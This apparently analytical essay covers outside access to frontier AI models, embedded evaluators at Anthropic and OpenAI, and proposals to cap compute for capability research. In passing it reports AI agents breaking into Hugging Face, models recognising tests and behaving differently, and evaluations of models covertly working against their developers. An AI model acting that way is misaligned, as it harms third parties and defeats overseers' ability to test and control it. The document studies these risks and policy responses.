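Structured access lets researchers use a model under controlled conditions, usually through its developer's servers, without receiving a copy. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane recommended in their 2022 paper *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that the planned NAIRR provide structured access as well as data and compute. They expected companies to stop releasing copies of their best models, both to make money from them and to prevent misuse, so compute alone would not let academics study those models. Companies would instead offer an application programming interface (API), through which a researcher's program sends requests to the model.

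Their cost comparison, now out of date, used a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They estimated that the study took fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each, with answers of similar length. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, the study would have cost about $24, and they gave $100 as an upper limit. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $4.6 million, and training PaLM, Google's 2022 model, between $9 million and $17 million. For about $9.5 million, a funder could have given each of some 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States $500 of compute, five times the upper limit for the bias study.

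Studies of today's AI agents, which work on a task for hours or days, are more expensive. R&D World describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and chip time to answer two research questions. That is still very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted a public platform that could host some models and connect researchers to others. Researchers could fine-tune a model (train it a little further on chosen examples) and study its internals remotely. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply for the riskier ones, and the operator would watch for misuse. Academics seemed well suited to this work because many care more about understanding a system than about building an impressive one. Persuading companies to join would be the hardest part, and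 might require payment or the prospect of more public trust. The NAIRR pilot already offers part of this, since its partners supply models as well as machines.

Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, gave the British government similar advice and added that larger grants of compute should come with stricter review. Another group of AI governance experts, in a submission also titled *Future of compute review*, argued that more academic compute would improve scrutiny of commercial research and shift incentives towards longer-term benefits. Those effects would depend on what the academics want to find out.

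### What different studies need

| Question | Access needed | Chips the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a released model give biased or false answers? | Queries | None, because the host runs the model |
| Does further training weaken a model's safeguards? | Fine-tuning | None if the host offers it, otherwise enough to hold and train the model |
| How does a model represent a concept? | Model internals | None if the host allows remote study, otherwise enough to hold the model |
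| When in training did a behaviour appear? | Saved versions of the model and training records | None if the developer lends its machines |
| Does a training method cause a behaviour? | New training runs that differ only in the method | Dozens to thousands |
| Does a company follow its own safety rules? | Staff, documents and internal messages | Almost none |

Compute for universities helps most with new training runs and with large models whose weights are public. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, the full memory of 25 H100s. A typical academic has at most eight chips, but a modest public grant would provide enough. The largest British grant, about 2 × 10^24 operations, could cover four training runs of 5 × 10^23 each. A team could use them to compare two training methods, running each twice, although the results might not hold for frontier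 models.

Researchers need a company's permission to study its unreleased models, however much compute they have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough: a company may use a dangerous model internally long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does this kind of evaluation itself.

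### Free accounts for academics

OpenAI's largest offer to academics covers only the first kind of study in the table. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers was to start with 10,000 participants in the summer of 2026 and grow to 100,000 through 2027. OpenAI selects the institutions that participants come from. Participants get hands-on support and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and can invite four colleagues. By default, OpenAI does not train on their data.

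The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027. R&D World reports that the commitment also includes a $50 million project with research institutions and work with the US Department of Energy. Even if all $250 million went to the 100,000 academics, each would get about $2,500, enough to rent 1,250 chip-hours at $2 each. That is an eighth of what the British Gateway route offers newcomers.

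Such a sum could still pay for many queries. But OpenAI designed the programme to help scientists use its models in their own fields, and a biologist with a free account may not be studying how the model fails. A separate OpenAI programme gives qualifying projects API credits, which are better suited to systematic testing because researchers can use a script to send thousands of prompts. But a company may restrict heavy use to prevent distillation.

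### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

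Companies have so far admitted specialist organisations as evaluators, not university groups. The Anthropic terms below come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The OpenAI terms come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, and from the assessors' statements.

| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | Main limits |
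|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access roughly equal to that of the company's risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with restrictions on staff contacts |
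| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, with a second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

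Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, comes closest to what the two companies promised. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Evaluators may therefore learn how the company uses its compute while the public does not.

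OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and the raw reasoning of a few models. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

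Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also says that Apollo has the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

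Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for such assessments yet, that the company expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company hasn't approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI's first phase is clearly less than Altman promised, though it could grow to match that promise.

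### What deeper access has revealed

The fullest results so far come from work at Anthropic that began before the September pledge. METR studied internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the increase, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The estimate has a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

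In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Ordinary users could not have worked this out by querying Claude. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

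Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes their work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up.

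His second reason is serious, because published capability secrets would help followers and reduce the leader's room to pause. It also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. Even the headline figure could make the race worse if it convinced close rivals that they had to hurry. Work by Emery-Xu and colleagues on public information suggests this could happen in a highly decisive race.

### Companies choose their examiners

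A company that selects its evaluators can pick sympathetic ones, exclude awkward questions, and decline to renew the arrangement after a critical report. Reuters reported in October (carried by CNA) that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. OpenAI's principles for assessors, released in September, include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security hole but could also delay embarrassing news.

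Outside scrutiny of company models requires access as well as money. METR takes no payment for this work and recently raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but companies supply it with model access and free tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. No donor can buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refuses, so an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill also loses access to the models it studies. An academic whose next paper depends on one company's model is in an even weaker position.

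METR's record suggests that evaluators who depend on companies for access don't always review them favourably. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR deeper access later that year. This is encouraging, but it involves only one well-funded evaluator and one company, and the public can't see which critics the companies never invited.

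Anderljung and colleagues propose that a public intermediary, such as NAIRR, could take applications and decide who gets access, so developers would no longer pick individual researchers. Developers would still decide whether to join and which models to offer. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest making models trained on public compute available through the platform, but this would not cover the most important models, because frontier developers train on chips they own or rent.

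Governments could also protect researchers who test released models in good faith. A company's terms of use may forbid trying to bypass a model's safeguards, and researchers who try may lose their accounts or be sued. A law could bar such penalties for researchers who follow privacy rules and report dangerous flaws to the company first. This would cost almost nothing and require no extra compute, but it wouldn't give researchers access to a model's internals or the company's records.

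Mandated access would be the strongest option. A regulator could choose the evaluators, set the scope and apply the same terms to every developer, so openness would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. Anderljung and colleagues raised compulsory access only for high-stakes government models. Applying it to frontier companies would require secure premises, skilled staff and a way to settle disputes over trade secrets. It would also do little about foreign developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction. These are real drawbacks, but without some compulsion a company can end the scrutiny when it becomes most inconvenient.

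### Effects on safety practice and releases

The clearest recorded change to a company's safety practices after outside scrutiny is modest. METR (2026) reported in March that an outside test of Anthropic's internal monitoring had found several weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. This is direct evidence that a finding can change a safety practice. But Anthropic had invited the test, so it provides little evidence about whether unwelcome researchers could achieve the same.

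Criticism of Anthropic's risk reports seems to have had less effect. Three months after METR criticized how the February report treated automated research, the company published its August report, which METR thought understated the acceleration. McCandlish has promised a fuller analysis and new safety measures. None of these reviews is known to have delayed or changed a model's release.

Public alarm has had more visible results. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Altman's promise to admit evaluators also came after details of the attack emerged. Regulators and companies can evidently react to a fault, but this one came to light because the agents attacked another company, not because an academic had studied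 the model. Whether the lawsuit changes how developers weigh speed against testing will depend partly on whether California wins and how much the case costs OpenAI.

Outside investigators examined the attack afterwards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three of them had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often incomplete or wrong. More time at the company and more people to read the records would probably have helped them more than access to a university computing cluster.

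## Moving compute inside companies away from capability research

A developer can slow its part of the race without giving chips to anyone, by moving them from capability research to safety work or to its customers. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development, has written the most detailed plans for making companies do this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered the US government four options in August 2026:

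- *A temporary pause* on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on customers.
- *Minimum shares* of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety work that the company publishes. That leaves 5% for everything else, including capability research.
- *A limit on the AI models that companies use to automate their own research*, for example only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
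- *A ceiling on risk*, for example less than a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as judged by independent assessors. At exactly 1% a month, the risk over a year would be about 11%.

They would start with the pause because it is the simplest, and then choose either minimum shares or the limit on models. They think the ceiling is the best rule in principle, but it needs the most preparation and relies on subjective judgments of risk.

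*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposed a cap on the share of compute that a company may use for capability research. Before any cap, companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the chip type, the user and whether the output feeds into training. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate capability work from everything else, and an independent auditor would verify the published totals.

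Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with a hypothetical company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers, which would let the company earn more while slowing down. The share for safety and other non-capability research rises by only seven percentage points, although that nearly triples it.

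### Where a year's delay could come from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. They think a one-year delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, so they want governments to use the time to agree on a more durable policy.

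Simple arithmetic, separate from their own estimate, gives a delay of similar length. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, 15% of it will equal today's 64% after about 12.6 months. Capability researchers whose share was cut from 64% to 15% would therefore always have the compute they would otherwise have had about a year earlier.

Research also depends on what people have already learned, so a lag in compute is not quite the same as a lag in capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a formula that allows for this. Capability F advances at the rate

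φ(F)·(x·K)^ε

where K is the company's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is when the company can use a model of capability F. Better models speed up research, so φ rises with F. With ε at 0.5, halving the research share cuts the pace by about 29%.

In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating a programmer's work to outperforming the best human experts. If a company used 15% of its compute for capability research instead of 64%, the formula gives about 27 months, a delay of nine months. The delay would be about six and a half months at ε = 0.3 and about ten and a half at ε = 0.7. A cap that started before AI could automate programming would lengthen these delays.

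The size of the delay therefore depends on several assumptions:

- *The starting share.* A company that already spends only half its compute on capability research loses less. The lag in compute falls from 12.6 months to about 10.
- *Growth in total compute.* If a company's fleet doubles once a year, the lag in compute is 25 months.
- *Returns to compute.* If researchers can make up for fewer chips by choosing better experiments, ε is low and the delay is short.
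- *Timing.* A cap has less left to slow if AI is already doing much of the research by January 2027.
- *Compliance.* The frontier moves at the pace of the fastest developer, so the estimate fails if one leading company ignores the cap or disguises its research.

Nobody has measured ε well for frontier research. A year is a reasonable guess under these assumptions, but half a year would not be surprising.

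### Whether customers or research should pay

In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. Gan considers whether extra compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers, and in his main scenario it should come from customers.

In his model, a company divides its compute into x for capability research, s for safety research and i for customers, so x + s + i = 1. The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S, which reduces all later danger. The monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI is

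λ = [h(F) + k(F)·v]·e^(−S)

where v is the speed at which capability is rising. The term h is the danger of each month spent at a given capability, and k is the danger of each step up. Adding λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Raising that share from 5% to 14.8% would therefore speed up learning by about 36%. After 18 months, the extra knowledge would make the monthly danger about 43% lower than it would otherwise be.

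A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit represents the threat of a rival catching up.

Moving compute from capability research to safety delays each new capability, whereas taking the compute from customers leaves the arrival dates unchanged. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to build before each capability arrives, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. At the allocation Gan examines, a unit of safety compute reduces hazard by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But slower research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that the company will free when it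 no longer needs capability research.

Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of the research chips can eventually serve customers. Gan's threshold is a customer share of 63.5% of compute after capability research ends. Above it, taking compute from customers reduces danger more per unit of service lost. Below it, capability research should give up compute too. If customers could use all the freed compute, their share would be 95%, and taking compute from them would be about 35% more effective per unit of service lost. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45%, and taking compute from research would be about 32% more effective.

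Gan cites mixed evidence from Anthropic on whether a company can switch chips from training to serving customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that it could make this switch, but it also warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure might not suit its later needs.

The better source of safety compute also depends on how much compute capability research uses. Under Gan's other assumptions, once research uses more than 64% of compute, taking safety compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that cutting research would free. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Not all of that is capability research, but the figures suggest that a company like Anthropic should take at least some safety compute from research.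 It should also do so if society wants much more safety work than the baseline allows, because each further cut to customers hurts them more.

With the baseline limit on lost services, the best plan that takes compute only from customer services reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The plan devotes relatively more compute to safety early on, because early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one more percentage point.

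These probabilities come from calibration rather than measurement. Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%, another judgment from the same scenario. Cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases largely because of this assumed productivity, and it would fall much less if safety research were much less productive. The model also covers only one company, leaves out rivals' responses, and assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best experts.

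### Giving the freed compute to academics

The safety share in Gan's model could go to a company's own staff or to outsiders, since the model doesn't distinguish between them. Even a small share would be large by university standards. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute for other research rises by seven percentage points. At OpenAI, that would be about 122,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025, or about 22 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

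Academics would be more independent of a company's commercial priorities than its own researchers. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said researchers who didn't work on language models often received too little or none as OpenAI concentrated on ChatGPT. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, disputed this account and said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's compute. The article doesn't single out safety teams, but they depend on the same executives for compute. An academic group with a guaranteed allocation could continue work that might delay a product.

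Working on the company's machines could let academics examine unreleased frontier models, which compute alone would not. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI will give Apollo Research selected unreleased models, saved versions from training, and the compute and tools to test them independently. OpenAI has also set rules for a secure site, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. University researchers could work under similar terms, but the company would control their access and could ask for redactions.

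Admitting more outsiders also creates more ways for secrets to leak. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its weights and research methods. Giving hundreds of academics access to them would weaken that protection. Keeping academics away from the company's secrets avoids this problem, though they could still rediscover and publish methods that help developers who are behind. For safety methods, publication is an advantage. Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish all code and outputs from the minimum safety share, with a few exceptions, and academics are more used to publishing their work than companies are.

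Company teams can start sooner than outside researchers, know the systems, and can intervene during a training run. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about a model's behaviour, which a university group working through grant applications could not do. In Gan's scenario, outsiders who needed six months to hire and begin work would miss a third of the 18 months, including the period when safety knowledge is most valuable.

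A sensible division of work would keep monitoring and urgent fixes inside the company, and give academics questions that take longer or that the company might prefer not to ask. Who receives the compute would make little difference to the pace of the company's own capability research, which depends on how much compute that research loses.

### What companies have promised and done

In 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. That amount was fixed, so it became a smaller share of the company's compute as its fleet of chips grew. If OpenAI had reserved a fifth of its 2023 chips for all four years, and its fleet had grown 2.7-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the private sector, the reserved chips would have been about 7% of its compute after one year and 1% after three. A cap on the share of compute would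 instead grow or shrink with the fleet. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, less than a year after the promise.

Safety work's current share of compute seems to be well below 20%. According to Anthropic figures cited by Gan, safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. If research took about two thirds of all its compute, safety received around 4% of the total, the same as the "before" figure for non-capability research in Larsen and Dean's example. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose what to count as safety work.

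In August 2026 OpenAI slowed model development after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes new monitoring, alignment and security measures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the model activity it covers. This is a direct safety tax, since OpenAI needs more compute to run the same workload. If the monitored activity took a fifth of OpenAI's compute, for example, the monitoring would take another 4%.

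Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was also delaying the start of pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. According to Mathur, the company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

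The original announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), presents these actions as first steps towards following rules that Amodei wants governments to adopt. He proposes a law covering risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the frontier. He rejects a complete stop because he believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

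The delay came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shareholders who had just bought in might have preferred an earlier model, so the company probably gave something up by waiting. But postponing a training run doesn't necessarily move compute to safety, because the company can use the chips for customers or smaller capability experiments in the meantime. Moving more than 100 experienced people may change its research more than the six-week delay does.

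Companies can also revise voluntary promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of safety precautions by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025 under the third level without fully meeting this commitment. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy, and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. The change appeared in a document on the company's website but not in the main version history.

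### One company's restraint and a rule for all

Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks alone. If all its rivals waited too, it would keep the lead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument for common standards in late November, saying that its own pause had hurt its competitive position and that it could not tell whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

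Amodei is more hopeful about a company acting alone. He argues that good practices spread through a "race to the top", because recruits and customers prefer companies that adopt them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which encourages others to do the same.

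Rivals' behaviour in August gives limited support to the hopeful view. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise on evaluators in September, but that was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

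A common cap removes much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, but it affects companies unequally. Suppose two companies have the same total compute, and one uses 64% of it for capability research while the other uses 30%. If both are capped at 15%, they end up with the same amount of research compute, and the first loses its advantage. The rule also has to define which chips count toward the total. A company with a million chips for AI and another million for advertising could use 150,000 for capability research if only the AI chips counted, or 300,000 if all of them did. Any company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips to serve customers.

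Lawmakers could also wait for a trigger before imposing a cap. IFP, an American think tank, proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and talent to safer uses, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would avoid slowing research that turns out to be safe, but the government would need to recognize that companies were approaching a threshold early enough to act.

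Companies might prefer to agree on a cap among themselves, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to do less research could qualify. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to limit competition over pollution-control equipment, and they settled without a trial. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging poor work.

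An agreement on AI safety would differ from both cases, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat it. A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic did, makes no agreement with its rivals. Following a binding law is also much safer than making a private deal, and companies can generally lobby for such a law together. They could also ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement, or Congress to grant an exemption. Publishing audited compute accounts is less risky than agreeing on a limit, although regulators might object if competitors used the information to coordinate.

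### Relabelling capability research

A company under a cap has an incentive to label capability research as something else. In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research ends up with 19% of compute and other research with 11%. If all of that 11% were capability research, the true share would be 30%, and the pace under Gan's formula, with ε at 0.5, would be about 26% higher than at the reported 19%.

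The categories also overlap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Conversations with customers can become training data, so Larsen and Dean would record that part of customer service separately. They count research as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety research, but it could discourage useful safety work by making it compete for the same small allowance.

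Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn of similar problems with laws that apply above a certain development cost or amount of compute. Ambiguous accounting leaves loopholes, while a badly designed standard can discourage companies from reducing risk. Likewise, if safety tests counted against a share cap, companies would have a reason to run fewer of them.

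*Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of proving that certain chips run models but do not train them. That would help to confirm how much compute serves customers, but it wouldn't separate safety research from capability research, since both involve training and running models. Reinforcement learning also makes running and training harder to tell apart, because a model generates many answers for each round of training.

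Lifland and colleagues' publication requirement avoids some of these judgments. A company would have little reason to hide a valuable method in its safety share if it had to publish the code and results. Auditors would mainly have to check that it had published everything. But any capability findings would reach every competitor, including foreign ones.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI suggests limiting capabilities instead of compute, by requiring companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Relabelling would then be irrelevant, since only the finished model would matter. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders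 also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Audited compute accounts and capability tests would probably work better together, because each could reveal cheating that the other missed.

### Whether domestic caps help China

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. A year's delay could therefore erase the American lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

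If the United States has a nine-month lead and slows by 12 months, it stays ahead only if China slows by more than three months. With a six-month lead, China has to slow by more than six months, and with a lead of just over a year, it doesn't have to slow at all. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. If followers rely mainly on distillation, as Epoch AI suspects, Lifland and colleagues are probably right. But nobody has measured how much a slower American frontier would delay Chinese developers, who also do original research.

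Some details of the AI Futures proposals could weaken the effect. Giving customers 51% of compute would let companies sell more access to their best models. This might give distillers more output to copy, although the models would be less capable than otherwise. Published safety research could also contain useful methods for improving capabilities. Both problems seem manageable, since companies can block suspicious customers and withhold the most sensitive results.

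Thezvi thinks the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei suggests and can protect it in other ways, so he considers China a weak reason to reject a slowdown. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* shows why others worry about China. DeepSeek released an open-weight model in December 2025 without publishing any evidence of prior safety testing. The article says the model was probably not dangerous, but warns that such behaviour strengthens the case for American companies to race and cut corners. Such behaviour also strengthens the case for an international agreement.

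Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much enthusiasm for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress and eventual coordination with China. President Trump rejected the idea. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wants to keep American export controls on chips and seek cooperation on safety. That combination could preserve the American lead during a slowdown, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt that safety is the main purpose.

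## Government control of chip supply and joint public projects

A government could also slow the race before companies receive their chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss two ways to do this. A production quota would limit how much AI compute chipmakers may produce each year. With a compute reserve, a public body would buy advanced chips and decide when to release them and to whom. Companies would keep the chips they already have, so total compute would still grow, but more slowly.

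### A production quota

A quota on chip production would give safety research more time to catch up, but it would also make chips scarcer and more expensive. Universities would probably suffer most. Suppose companies buy 95 of every 100 chips and universities buy the other five. Universities have fixed budgets, so the number of chips they buy falls in inverse proportion to the price. Companies expect to earn money from their chips, so they cut back by only about 0.5% for each 1% rise in price. If a quota reduces production by 20%, the price rises by about 53%. Companies end up with 19% fewer chips and universities with 35% fewer. The quota doesn't control who gets the remaining chips, so the government would need a separate subsidy to protect universities.

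In this example, chipmakers earn 23% more by selling fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that limiting supply could in theory raise producers' profits, but think this unlikely because so few firms make AI chips that they can already charge high prices. They expect a quota to reduce profits and face lasting opposition from powerful firms. Chipmakers would also have less reason to build factories, which take years and cost many billions of dollars. If the quota turned out to be a mistake, lifting it might not produce more chips for several years.

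### A compute reserve

A chip reserve would buy most or all cutting-edge chips at market value, which would preserve chipmakers' incentive to expand. It could then resell the chips or rent out time on them, and turn away large buyers it hadn't vetted. Sastry and colleagues compare it to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve and to central banks, which control the supply of oil and money.

In their example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If it decides that AI is advancing too fast for society to adapt, buyers get half of each order, and the reserve buys the other half and keeps it for at least six months. The table applies this rule to a company that has 100,000 chips and wants to double its fleet every six months. It assumes that every review reaches the same decision and that the reserve releases each batch to the company after exactly six months.

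| Time | Chips without a reserve | Chips with a reserve | Chips held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 6 months | 200,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| 12 months | 400,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 18 months | 800,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |

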